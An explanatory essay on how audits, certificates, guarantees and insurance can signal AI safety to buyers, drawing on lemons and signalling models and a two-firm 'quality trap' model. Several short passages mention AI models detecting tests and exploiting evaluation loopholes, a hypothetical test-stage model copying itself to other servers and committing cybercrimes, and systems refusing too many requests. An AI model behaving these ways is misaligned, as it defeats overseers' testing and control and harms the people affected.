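# Third-party assurance, guarantees and certification as signals of safety in the competition for AI users

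## Why AI users cannot see safety, and what developers offer instead

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) can use third-party assurance, guarantees and certification to persuade customers that a product is safe when those customers cannot check for themselves. An outside firm may inspect the product and publish its verdict. The company may promise to pay if the product causes damage, and an insurer may back that promise with its own money. Economists call such an act a signal when it is worthwhile for a safe developer but not for a careless one, because buyers can then learn something from it.

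Buyers in many markets know less than sellers, which is one reason washing machines come with guarantees and doctors and barbers need licences. The gap is wide in AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders, including users, investors and insurers, largely cannot see how developers build, test and safeguard the most capable systems.

### How hidden quality drives out safe sellers

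*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of what happens to a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Its example is used cars. Someone who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. A buyer cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell for the same price. Owners of sound cars cannot get what their cars are worth and tend to keep them, so the cars left for sale are mostly lemons.

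The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose buyers value a safe system at 100 and a careless one at 60. The safe system costs 85 to provide, because of testing and safeguards, and the careless one costs 50. The two are equally common and buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will offer at most the average value, 80. At that price the safe seller loses 5 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers work out that only careless systems remain, and the price settles between 50 and 60.

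In the end buyers aren't cheated, because they pay a careless system's price for a careless system. The harm is that safe systems are no longer sold, even though a safe system was worth 15 more to buyers than it cost to provide and a careless one only 10 more.

If a share *q* of the systems is safe, buyers offer 60 + 40*q*, which covers the safe seller's cost of 85 only if *q* is at least 0.625, or five systems in eight. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. So even when *q* is above 0.625, one safe developer among many could drop its safeguards, save 35 per sale and still charge almost the same price. If enough developers do this, the share of safe systems falls below five in eight and the remaining safe sellers leave too.

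When there are many grades of quality, a market can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's example, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any given car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

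Several writers think the AI market is open to this problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that consumers who cannot assess a system's risk cannot adjust what they will pay for it, and so cannot put pressure on companies that spend too little on safety. Brundage and colleagues add that less cautious developers can make much the same claims as responsible ones at lower cost. Both are arguments about incentives, not evidence that safe developers have left the market. It also helps that AI companies, unlike the owner of a used car, sell year after year and have a reputation to lose. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies because disappointed customers can stop buying, though this works only if they notice the product's faults.

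### Why safety is hard to notice even after use

Economists sort products by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, which buyers judge by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which have qualities that buyers cannot judge well even after use. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) lists the usual examples: car repairs, medical treatment, and taxi rides in a strange city, where even on arrival the passenger cannot tell whether the driver took the shortest route.

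Users can check an AI system's price on its website and judge its speed within a minute. They need a few days to learn whether it writes pleasant prose. They can also see some unreliability, as when a program it has written fails to run. But safety, and reliability in unusual cases, are mostly credence qualities, which users cannot readily judge even after using the system. This is in good part because serious failures are rare. Suppose a careless system does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 uses and a safe one once in 100,000. The careless system is ten times as dangerous, but someone who uses it 500 times in a year has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such harm, compared with about 99.5 per cent for the safe system.

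Across a million such users, the difference is obvious, at roughly 50,000 serious failures against 5,000. An outside body that pools their experience can therefore sometimes judge what no single user can. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines credence attributes as those that outsiders can identify only from trends over repeated observations, and it counts safety against rare threats among them. It also describes a harder class, called Potemkin attributes. Outsiders cannot uncover these through any amount of observation, because they concern what happened inside the company, such as how thoroughly it tested a system before release.

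Published test scores are of limited help. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applied the lemons problem to AI in a simulated market. Each system had an accuracy score that buyers might see and a data quality, often hidden, that represented how well it worked outside the test. In one version of the market, four systems in ten were good and six were lemons, but two of the lemons had the same high accuracy score as the good systems. A buyer who picked at random among the high scorers would still get a lemon one time in three. Users' past experience also becomes outdated because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so a year of good service may have come from a system that no longer exists.

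### Risks that the developer does not know either

Developers often do not know how safe their own systems are, although the discussion so far has assumed that only users lack this knowledge. "Unknown risk" can therefore mean a risk unknown only to the user or one unknown to the developer as well, and the difference matters for what follows.

Akerlof's unravelling does not occur when neither buyers nor sellers know the quality of what is being sold. In his example of evenly spread quality, suppose the owners know no more about their cars than the buyers do. The average car is then worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so trade goes ahead. Shared ignorance does not drive safe sellers away, but it leaves customers exposed to harm. It also limits what a signal can achieve, since a developer cannot pass on knowledge it does not have. A company that sincerely underestimates its risks may offer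 a generous guarantee simply because it is confident. Askell and colleagues worry about this sort of developer, which spends too little on precautions because it believes its system is harmless.

Developers' own knowledge of safety seems patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even these companies, which knew more about their models than their customers did, were uncertain about this risk.

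An outside check can sometimes find safety problems that the developer missed, as well as convey what the developer already knows. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, outside testers may miss its problems as easily as the developer does.

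### Four things a developer can offer

Assurance is any outside check of a developer's safety claims, and an audit is its most thorough form. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They want auditors of the most capable AI to have deep access to non-public information. For example, a developer might let an outside firm read its incident logs, test its model with the safety filters switched off, and interview staff about whether they followed the company's rules.

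A certificate is a third party's public statement that a product or company meets a stated standard. For example, a testing body might announce that a customer-service chatbot has passed its published tests for leaking personal data. An audit can fill a long report that few people ever see, whereas a certificate summarizes an assessment in a form that a buyer can take in at a glance. The summary leaves out much of the detail. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways certification can fail: a company may be certified without meeting the standard, or the standard may fail to achieve what its designers wanted even when the company meets it. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market, provided it is rigorous and independent enough.

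A guarantee is a promise to compensate the customer if the product fails in a stated way. Warranties are guarantees, and so are indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. For example, a developer might promise to pay a business customer's legal costs if text from its model leads to a copyright suit. Akerlof observed that a guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. The buyer no longer needs to know how often the product fails, only whether the seller can and will pay.

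An insurance-backed signal is a guarantee or certificate that an insurer has put its own money behind. For example, an insurer might test a retailer's AI sales agent and agree to pay, up to a fixed sum, if the agent grants discounts the retailer never authorised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers' public judgements of safety are credible because insurers lose money when they are wrong. Trout works for an AI insurance company. The company did not fund the article, but its business depends on buyers accepting that argument. The argument still has force, at least for losses the insurer would have to pay.

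All four can fail as signals if a careless developer can obtain them as cheaply as a safe one.

### Consumers and business buyers

People who sign up for a chatbot take the terms on offer. They will not read an audit report, and they have little use for an indemnity they would have to sue to enforce. A badge, a familiar name, or a simple money-back promise might reach them instead.

A bank or a hospital is better placed. It can ask for test results and audit reports before it signs, write its requirements into the contract, and insist that the vendor cover certain losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call uncertainty about risk a major barrier to adoption by large companies, and they note that AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. (An unlimited promise is still worth no more than the assets of the company that makes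 it.)

Tomei and colleagues model a cautious buyer as valuing a project at E(*X*) − λσ(*X*), where E(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is the buyer's dislike of uncertainty. For a buyer with a λ of 0.5, a project with an expected return of 100 and a spread of 40 is worth 80. If an audit or an indemnity halves the spread, the project is worth 90, even though its expected return hasn't changed. Business buyers therefore have reason to pay for assurance even when they think the product is probably fine.

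Bargaining power does not ensure that a buyer can judge safety, however. Brundage and colleagues point out that buyers mostly rely on two kinds of assessment. Developers assess their own systems with inside access but have an interest in the result, while outside assessors are more independent but often lack the access needed to judge risk. A large company has lawyers to demand documents but may have nobody who can interpret them. This is one of the main arguments for shared audits, which would spare each buyer from attempting its own.

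### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

The hospital's patients did not choose the AI system and have no contract with its developer. Harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers is called third-party harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Bias in this software is more likely to hurt the defendants than the authority that bought it.

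Trout sorts accidents by who suffers them and by how large and frequent they are. The examples for AI run as follows.

| | A customer suffers the harm | An outsider suffers the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer takes faulty advice from a model and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Large (over $100 million), rare and sudden | A company's AI coding agent, bought from another firm, puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

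The table covers accidents only. It leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse, since wrongdoers cannot buy insurance for harm they intend.

Market pressure works best in the left-hand column, where the person at risk is also the person paying. Trout therefore expects liability law, and insurance with it, to matter less there and more in the right-hand column. If each careless system in the earlier example of two AI systems also does 30 worth of expected damage to strangers, buyers still value it at 60, because the damage is not theirs, and it still costs 50 to provide. The sale goes through and leaves the world 20 worse off. Better information does not help, because a buyer who knew all about the damage but cared only about their own interests would still pay 60. In Trout's example of the escaped model, the developer had not released a product, so it had no customers for a certificate to reassure.

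## When a guarantee or certificate tells safe developers from careless ones

A guarantee or certificate helps a buyer choose only if careless developers do not offer the same one. Economists have worked out when this is the case, starting from a model of hiring.

### Why a signal must cost a careless developer more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how employers can learn anything from an applicant's education if they cannot see how productive the applicant will be. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Schooling adds nothing to what they produce, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* in money, time and effort, and the more productive workers only half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *t* then raises a worker's wage by 1, so less productive workers won't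 do it if *t* is more than 1, and more productive workers will if *t* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

Economists call an outcome separating when only the better type sends the signal, and pooling when both types behave alike, so the signal gives no information. Spence's central condition for separation is that the signal must cost the better type less. If an AI safety badge cost every developer the same and every applicant received it, safe and careless developers would make the same choice.

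Employers in Spence's model also learn from experience by seeing how their recruits perform and revising the wages they offer, so a belief about education lasts only if the results support it. AI buyers learn much less this way because serious failures are rare. They may keep paying extra for a certificate long after careless developers have learned how to get one.

Signalling can also be wasteful, leaving everyone worse off. If half the workers are of each type and nobody signals, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but have less than 1.5 left after schooling costs. The case for safety signals is stronger than the case for schooling in this example, because an audit may uncover faults and a guarantee pays for damage.

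### How large a guarantee has to be

A guarantee costs a careless developer more than a safe one because the careless developer pays out more often. Spence applied signalling to guarantees in a 1977 paper on producer liability. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) explains that in Spence's model, high-quality firms offer larger warranties than low-quality firms, and customers who know this can judge quality from the warranty.

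The condition is easy to write down. Let *p*ₛ be the probability that a safe developer's system fails a given customer during a year, and *p*ᵤ the probability for a careless developer's system. Either developer can promise to pay *G* after a failure, and customers pay a price premium of *P* for a system that comes with the promise. The guarantee separates the two if

*p*ₛ·*G* ≤ *P* ≤ *p*ᵤ·*G*

Suppose a safe developer has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay out on each customer's guarantee, a careless developer has a 5 per cent chance, and customers pay $20,000 more for a product with the guarantee. The guarantee then distinguishes the two developers only if the payout is between $400,000 and $2 million. A $1 million guarantee costs the safe developer an average of $10,000 per customer and the careless one $50,000, so only the safe developer offers it. If the payout is $200,000, the careless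 developer's average cost falls to $10,000, so it offers the guarantee too. If the payout is $3 million, even the safe developer would lose an average of $10,000 per customer on the guarantee, so neither offers it.

When failures are rare, the promised payout must be very large. If the probability of failure is one in 100,000 for a safe developer and one in 10,000 for a careless one, the payout would have to be between $200 million and $2 billion for the same $20,000.

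### When every seller offers a full guarantee

Unlike Spence, Grossman concluded that every seller, good or bad, may end up offering full cover. His argument starts with boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number inside but may keep quiet. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said so. Buyers should also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, so the seller gains nothing by withholding the number.

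This works only for claims that an outsider can easily check afterwards, such as a diamond's weight. It doesn't work for a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, or for a developer's claim that its model is safe. For qualities like these, Grossman considers guarantees against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A full guarantee pays the customer the difference in value between a working product and a failed one, so the customer has no reason to care how likely failure is. If a seller offers less, customers should suspect that it hopes to profit from their ignorance and refuse the offer, so even a monopolist with a bad product does best to offer a full guarantee.

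Customers cannot use such a guarantee to tell safe developers from careless ones, but they lose nothing by that, because the seller bears the cost of failure. Whether careless sellers can stay in the market depends on competition. Full cover is worth at least $50,000 to a customer who would lose $1 million in a failure and who assumes that any system without a guarantee comes from a careless developer. A careless developer can afford to offer cover at that price. But if there are enough safe developers to serve everyone, they will undercut one another until the price premium is closer to their own cost of $10,000, which careless developers cannot match. The $20,000 in the example depends on some competition of this kind.

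Copyright promises may be an example of Grossman's result. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and that within months companies including OpenAI and Adobe had made similar promises. They all have ties to an AI insurance company, and they consider these promises credible signals of quality. But when all the large vendors make the same promise, it protects customers without helping them choose between vendors.

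### Promises that a developer cannot keep

The calculations above apply to a developer that can pay what it promises. Suppose the careless developer has only $300,000. It can still promise $1 million, but it cannot lose more than it has. The promise therefore costs it an average of 5 per cent of $300,000, or $15,000. That is less than the $20,000 it gains, so it offers the same guarantee as the safe developer. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

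Larger guarantees do not help. If customers come to expect a guarantee of $1.8 million, a safe developer with ample assets bears an average cost of $18,000, while the careless one still bears $15,000. The guarantee now costs the careless developer less than the safe one, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

Having many customers makes this worse if one flaw in a model can affect them all at once. If the same careless developer sells to 50 businesses, collects $1 million in price premiums and spends the money as it comes in, it still has only $300,000 to lose. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all 50 systems fail together, its promises cost it an average of $15,000 in total.

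An insurer that charges by risk can restore the difference between safe and careless developers. Customers can rely on the $1 million because the insurer has it, and the insurer collects the expected cost from the developer in advance. If it adds 20 per cent for its own expenses, it charges the safe developer $12,000 and the careless one $60,000, so only the safe developer gains by buying the cover. Trout describes such charges as a way to make a firm bear expected losses before any accident. But a judgment-proof firm has no reason of its own to insure against debts it could escape through bankruptcy, so customers must insist on the cover where the law does not require it.

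A flat insurance charge does not separate safe developers from careless ones. Suppose the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges everyone the average expected payout, with nothing added for expenses. If eight developers in ten are safe, $1 million of cover costs $18,000 and both kinds buy it. If only half are safe, it costs $30,000 and neither kind buys it. For this reason, Grossman thought that guarantees should come from the seller, so that the terms vary with the seller's quality. He made an exception for insurers that know enough to charge different sellers different prices, which seemed to be rare in 1981.

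AI insurers may not know enough to price each developer's own risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that they may have to price by rough indicators such as a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys its systems. Trout points out that even this would discourage firms from taking on ever more risky business, because their premiums would grow with it. But a careful vendor and a reckless one that matched on these indicators would pay the same premium, and proof of insurance would not distinguish them.

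### Customers who do not claim, and customers who take less care

A guarantee is also cheap for a careless developer to copy if few customers claim on it. In the example, if only three in ten of those entitled to $1 million ever claimed it, the careless developer's average cost would again be $15,000. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, modelled a market in which half the customers always claim and half never do. Firms in the model improve quality only as far as doing so saves them warranty payments. A firm that sold only to people who never claim would save nothing by improving quality, so it would offer the lowest quality possible. Those customers are better off buying the same products as the people who do claim, even though they pay for cover they will not use. Golding also found that firms have no incentive to make claiming as easy as possible.

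*Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* argues that customers who do not read or understand a guarantee's terms tend to overestimate the product's quality, and that firms can profit from the mistake. If a careless developer's product fails five times as often as a safe developer's, but the fine print excludes four fifths of those failures, its guarantee costs it no more than the safe developer's unrestricted one.

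Guarantees can also make customers less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Grossman's main result assumes that customers cannot affect the chance of failure, but users of AI often can. Suppose a business pays $15,000 a year for staff to review the work of a safe developer's AI agent. Without the review, the chance that the agent causes a $1 million loss in a given year rises from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the developer covers the whole loss, the business saves money by dropping the review. The developer's expected payout then rises from $10,000 to $40,000, which is twice the price premium, so it withdraws the guarantee.

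The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer. Dropping the review adds three percentage points to the risk, so the customer will keep it if their share of the loss is more than $500,000. That limits the payout to less than $500,000, which is still above the $400,000 needed to deter the careless developer. If the review cost $20,000, the customer's share would have to be at least $667,000. The payout could then be no more than about $333,000, which is too little to stop the careless developer from copying the guarantee, so no guarantee could both keep the customer careful and separate the developers.

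Developers can become careless too. A guarantee gives a developer a reason to maintain its safeguards after the sale, but insurance that covers the payments removes much of that reason. Insurers respond by monitoring the developer, making it pay part of each claim, setting conditions for cover, and adjusting premiums. Trout also lists refusing to pay when the insured firm has been grossly negligent. That may protect the insurer at the customer's expense, because the customer could be left with a guarantee from a developer that cannot pay.

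### How strict a certificate has to be

A developer pays for certification up front, so having few assets to lose later does not make a certificate cheaper. What has to differ is the chance of passing. Let *f* be the fee, *q*ₛ a safe developer's pass rate and *q*ᵤ a careless developer's. If customers pay a price premium of *P* for a certified system, the certificate separates the two when

*q*ᵤ·*P* < *f* ≤ *q*ₛ·*P*

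Suppose it costs $10,000 to apply for a certificate that lets a developer charge $20,000 more. A safe developer with a 90 per cent chance of passing can expect $18,000 in extra revenue, which is more than the fee, so it applies. A careless one with a 30 per cent chance can expect only $6,000 and stays away. If a lenient auditor passes 70 per cent of careless developers, their expected revenue from applying rises to $14,000 and they apply too. With equal numbers of each kind applying, only 56 per cent of certified developers would be safe, against 50 per cent in the whole market. Buyers who didn't know this would overpay, while those who did would stop paying the $20,000 premium, and safe developers would lose the benefit of certification.

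The obvious solution is a stricter test, but another is to make failure expensive, which Cihon and colleagues recommend based on earlier research on certification. Suppose the lenient auditor published the names of developers that failed, and each lost $20,000 in business as a result. Careless developers would now lose $2,000 on average by applying, while safe ones would still gain $6,000. But Cihon and colleagues also warn that burdensome assessments deter applicants who would pass. A penalty for failure may likewise deter safe developers that fear failing by bad luck.

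An insurer stands to lose much more than a certifier by being lenient with a careless developer. The certifier still keeps its fee, though its reputation may suffer later. An insurer that mistakes the developer for a safe one collects $12,000 for cover that will cost it $50,000 on average.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A strict and honest certifier may choose to tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

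Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, give a similar but extreme example in which the certifier tests nothing. Each seller's chance of having a good product is somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and a seller earns θ² if buyers believe that chance is θ. The certifier offers every seller the same blank certificate for 0.25. Buyers assume that θ is 0 for any seller without one, so an uncertified seller earns nothing. They assume that a certified seller is average, with a θ of 0.5, so that seller earns 0.25 and pays all of it to the certifier. Practically every seller buys the certificate, and buyers learn nothing from it. An AI certifier could be in a similar position if large customers turned away every uncertified vendor without asking what the certifier had tested.

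Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, although rivals may compete by being lenient instead. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) models how fees affect what a certifier reveals. In the model, a certifier that charges one flat fee has to blur its grades, because weak sellers will not pay much to have their weakness exposed. If the fee depends on the grade, the certifier can report quality exactly and earn the same profit. Regulators have tended to favour flat fees because they expect a certifier that gains more from good grades to inflate them. The model leaves out that incentive, so it shows a drawback of flat fees but not that they are a mistake.

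Pass-or-fail labels are common. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives expected energy use and cost. Coarse labels can still do some good. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier leads sellers to provide better products than they otherwise would, though not as good as if buyers could see quality for themselves.

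It also matters who buys the certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that if sellers decide whether to seek certification, buyers can learn something from a missing certificate, since the seller may be hiding low quality. If buyers commission the check, a missing certificate is not a sign of low quality. This is an argument for letting AI developers pay for their own certificates, although doing so creates an obvious conflict of interest.

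### The four instruments compared

In the table, the coverage limit is the most that an insurance policy will pay.

| | What a buyer can learn | Who loses money if it is wrong | How a careless developer can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report | How the developer tests and manages its systems, and any faults the auditor found | Mainly the customer; the auditor risks its reputation | Limit what the auditor may examine |
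| Certificate | That the product or company met a stated standard | Mainly the customer; the certifier risks its reputation | Find a lenient certifier, or prepare only for the test |
| Guarantee | That the developer expects few payouts, if it has the money to pay | The developer, up to what it owns | Own little, exclude most failures, or make claiming tedious |
| Insurance-backed signal | That an insurer accepted the risk at a price the developer would pay | The insurer, up to the coverage limit | Find an insurer that charges a flat rate or misjudges the risk |

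### When the developer does not know its own risk

A developer decides whether to offer a guarantee based on what it believes its failure rate to be. Suppose it believes the annual rate is 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent. It will promise each customer $1 million if its system fails, expecting this to cost $10,000 per customer when the true expected cost is $50,000. If it has ten customers whose systems fail independently, there is a 60 per cent chance that it pays nothing in the first year and doesn't discover its mistake. Its guarantee shows only that it is confident. Trout suspects that overconfidence also shapes the race to build advanced AI, where the company most willing to rush ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk of disaster.

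Outside testing can reveal things that even the developer did not know. Suppose a developer thinks its failure rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. A $1 million guarantee would cost it $30,000 per customer on average, which is more than the guarantee would bring in, so it does not offer one. A test that showed which rate was correct would be worth buying at $3,000 per customer. Half the time the developer would find that it could offer the guarantee and make $10,000 per customer, an average gain of $5,000 before paying for the test. The other half of the time it would learn that it has a problem to fix.

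Certifiers may nevertheless supply too little testing. In Celik and Strausz's model, sellers are partly informed about their own quality, and a monopoly certifier can get them to reveal what they know by selling the same blank certificate at many prices. Sellers who are confident in their product choose a high price, and buyers infer that confidence from the choice. The certifier keeps all the value this adds to trade, but it can't keep all the gains from testing, because an informative test is worth most to the sellers most likely to do well on it. If the certifier offers good tests to weak sellers, it must give strong sellers a better deal to stop them from posing as weak.

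In Celik and Strausz's numerical example, trade is worth 0.25 when buyers know nothing about individual sellers, about 0.33 when they know what the sellers know, and 0.5 when testing reveals quality perfectly. The certifier profits most by doing no testing, which leaves the value of trade at about 0.33. They conclude that regulators should concentrate on encouraging testing. Their result is for a single certifier, and competing certifiers might behave differently.

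Insurers are also uncertain about AI risks, and they charge more because of it. Trout explains that an insurer must hold more capital against losses that vary widely. An insurer that could not tell whether a developer's failure rate was 1 per cent or 5 per cent might price it at 4 per cent to be cautious. Cover of $1 million would then cost $40,000, twice the price premium, and a safe developer could not afford the signal. Trout thinks people make too much of the shortage of data on past AI losses, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to look for weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station. Trout worries more that the technology changes too fast for past losses to be a guide. If testing convinced the insurer that the rate was 1 per cent, the charge could fall to around $12,000 and the safe developer could afford the cover again, at least until it replaced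 the tested model.

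## Models and simulations of developers competing for users

The examples so far took the price premium for a certified or guaranteed system as given. In a market, that premium depends on what rival developers offer and on how many users can tell the difference. Several recent papers model this competition, some with equations and some with simulated firms and users. Their results depend heavily on how they assume firms and users behave.

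### Two developers and a certificate that few users understand

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two firms that sell AI systems. Each firm first chooses low or high quality, where high quality means fewer errors. A high-quality firm then decides how much certification to buy. Finally, both firms set their prices.

A high-quality system is worth *v* more to each user because it makes fewer mistakes. It costs the firm a fixed sum *F* to develop and *c* more per user to run. It is also slower, which costs each user ℓ in convenience. Certificates are always truthful, and only a high-quality firm can buy one. The firm chooses an intensity *x*, which stands for how much audited and clearly presented evidence it provides, at a cost of *kx*²/2. The share of users who understand that the system is better is

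λ(*x*) = λ₀ + ρ*x*

Here λ₀ is the share of users who would recognise high quality without any certification, and ρ is how many more users each unit of certification reaches. Users who recognise the quality count the full benefit *v* when they choose a system, while the others notice only that the better system is slower. The average user therefore sees an advantage of Δ = λ(*x*)*v* − ℓ. Everyone who ends up with the better system still gets the full benefit, whether or not they expected it.

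Users also lean towards one firm or the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as habit or the software they already use. The strength of this attachment is *t*. When both firms offer the same quality, they split the market and each earns *t*/2, or *t*/2 − *F* if both have chosen high quality.

Suppose one firm chooses high quality and its rival chooses low. The high-quality firm's most profitable level of certification is

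*x* = ρ*vB* / (9*tk* − ρ²*v*²), where *B* = 3*t* − *c* − ℓ + λ₀*v*

The firm buys more certification when more users already recognise quality, because *B* rises with λ₀. It therefore does the least to inform users when the fewest of them can recognise quality.

Two thresholds then determine what the firms do. F_H is the most that a firm would spend on developing high quality while its rival is low-quality, and F_L is the most it would spend if its rival were already high-quality:

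F_H = *kB*² / [2(9*tk* − ρ²*v*²)] − *t*/2

F_L = *t*/2 − (3*t* − Δ + *c*)² / (18*t*)

Both firms can remain low-quality if *F* is at least F_H, and both can remain high-quality if *F* is at most F_L. If F_L < *F* < F_H, one firm offers high quality and the other low quality. If F_H < *F* < F_L, both firms may settle on low quality or both on high quality, depending on what each expects the other to do.

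### The quality trap

The table shows what happens if one firm upgrades while the other stays low-quality, first when one user in five recognises quality unaided and then when three in five do. It uses *t* = *k* = 1, ρ = 0.5, *v* = 2, ℓ = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.2.

| | λ₀ = 0.2 | λ₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification the upgrading firm buys (*x*) | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| Users who then understand | 36% | 81% |
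| Advantage the average user sees (Δ) | 0.425 | 1.325 |
| Upgrading firm's share of users | 49% | 64% |
| Upgrading firm's profit | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Low-quality rival's profit | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| F_H | −0.078 | 0.223 |
| F_L | −0.025 | 0.237 |
| Where the market settles | Both low | Both high |

If both firms are low-quality, each earns 0.5. When λ₀ is 0.2, a firm that upgraded alone would earn only 0.22, so neither upgrades. The average user sees an advantage of 0.425 in the better system, which is less than the 0.5 it costs to serve that user with it. F_H is negative, so a firm would not upgrade even if developing the better system were free.

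Society would nevertheless gain if one firm upgraded. The net gain for each of its users would be 1.2, which is a benefit of 2 minus 0.3 for slowness and 0.5 for the extra running cost. With 49 per cent of users, the total would be about 0.585, or about 0.33 after subtracting 0.2 for development and 0.053 for certification. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, in which both firms stay low-quality although a market with one high-quality firm would be better. With these numbers, the trap exists for any development cost up to about 0.54.

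When λ₀ is 0.6, a firm that upgrades alone raises its profit slightly, from 0.5 to 0.52. Its rival's profit falls to 0.26, but the rival can raise it to 0.3 by upgrading too. Both firms then earn 0.3, less than when both were low-quality. Users gain 1.2 each, because they receive 1.7 in extra value and pay 0.5 more. Both firms would earn more under a binding agreement to stay low-quality, but without one, each gains by upgrading, whatever the other does.

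The change between the two cases is quite abrupt. With the other numbers unchanged, the low-quality market can survive until about 57 per cent of users recognise quality unaided, and the high-quality market can survive once about 53 per cent do. Between those shares, either can last, so two similar markets might end up with very different products.

### How certification, liability and minimum standards differ

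Zhang and colleagues compare three policies that could get firms out of the trap. A government could standardise tests and labels, which would raise λ₀ or ρ, or make certificates cheaper, which would lower *k*. All of these work only through users who understand the result. In the example with λ₀ at 0.2, cheaper certificates alone would get firms out of the trap only if the cost fell by almost four fifths, to about 0.22. The upgrading firm would then buy enough certification to reach every user.

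Liability makes low quality more expensive to sell, even if users understand nothing about quality. If high quality prevents harm worth *d* per user and the firm must pay a share *m* of that harm, the extra cost of serving a user with the better system falls from *c* to *c* − *md*. In the same example, both firms would upgrade once *md* reached about 0.75. Liability always makes a low-quality market harder to sustain, but it may do the same to a market with one cheap product and one reliable one. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability could discourage useful products, keep out new firms and make AI systems refuse too many requests. Liability also has little effect on a judgment-proof firm.

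A minimum standard bans the low-quality system. Compared with two low-quality firms, it changes welfare by *v* − ℓ − *c* − 2*F*, a gain of 0.8 in this example. If the system were for drafting party invitations, and fewer mistakes were worth only 0.7 to users instead of 2, the ban would reduce welfare by 0.5, because people would pay for reliability they hardly need. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour standards for particular uses, such as medicine or legal compliance, over a single standard for all AI.

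They also suggest reducing liability for firms that pass an audit, which would give firms a reason to seek certification even when few users understand it. This would also weaken the pressure from liability, so it makes sense only if unsafe firms could not easily pass the audit.

### What the two-firm model leaves out

The quality trap can occur even when certificates are truthful and no careless firm obtains one. But assuming that certificates are truthful makes the high-quality outcome look easier to reach than it is. If a lenient certifier also passed the low-quality firm, users who understood what the certificate meant would have no reason to pay extra for it.

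The high-quality outcome can also break down if both firms have to keep buying certification. In the model, neither firm buys it once both are high-quality, because certification would not win customers from the other. But an uncertified high-quality firm may look just like a low-quality one. If both had to keep certifying at the level in the example, each would earn only 0.21. Either could earn 0.26 by dropping to low quality, so the market would end up with one high-quality firm and one low-quality firm.

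Firms in the model also notice at once when a rival cuts quality, and respond by buying certification. This threat helps keep quality high at both firms. If the rival bought no certification, a firm that cut quality in the λ₀ = 0.6 case would earn 0.38 instead of 0.3, and high quality would not last. Real developers may find it hard to tell whether a competitor has quietly reduced its safety testing.

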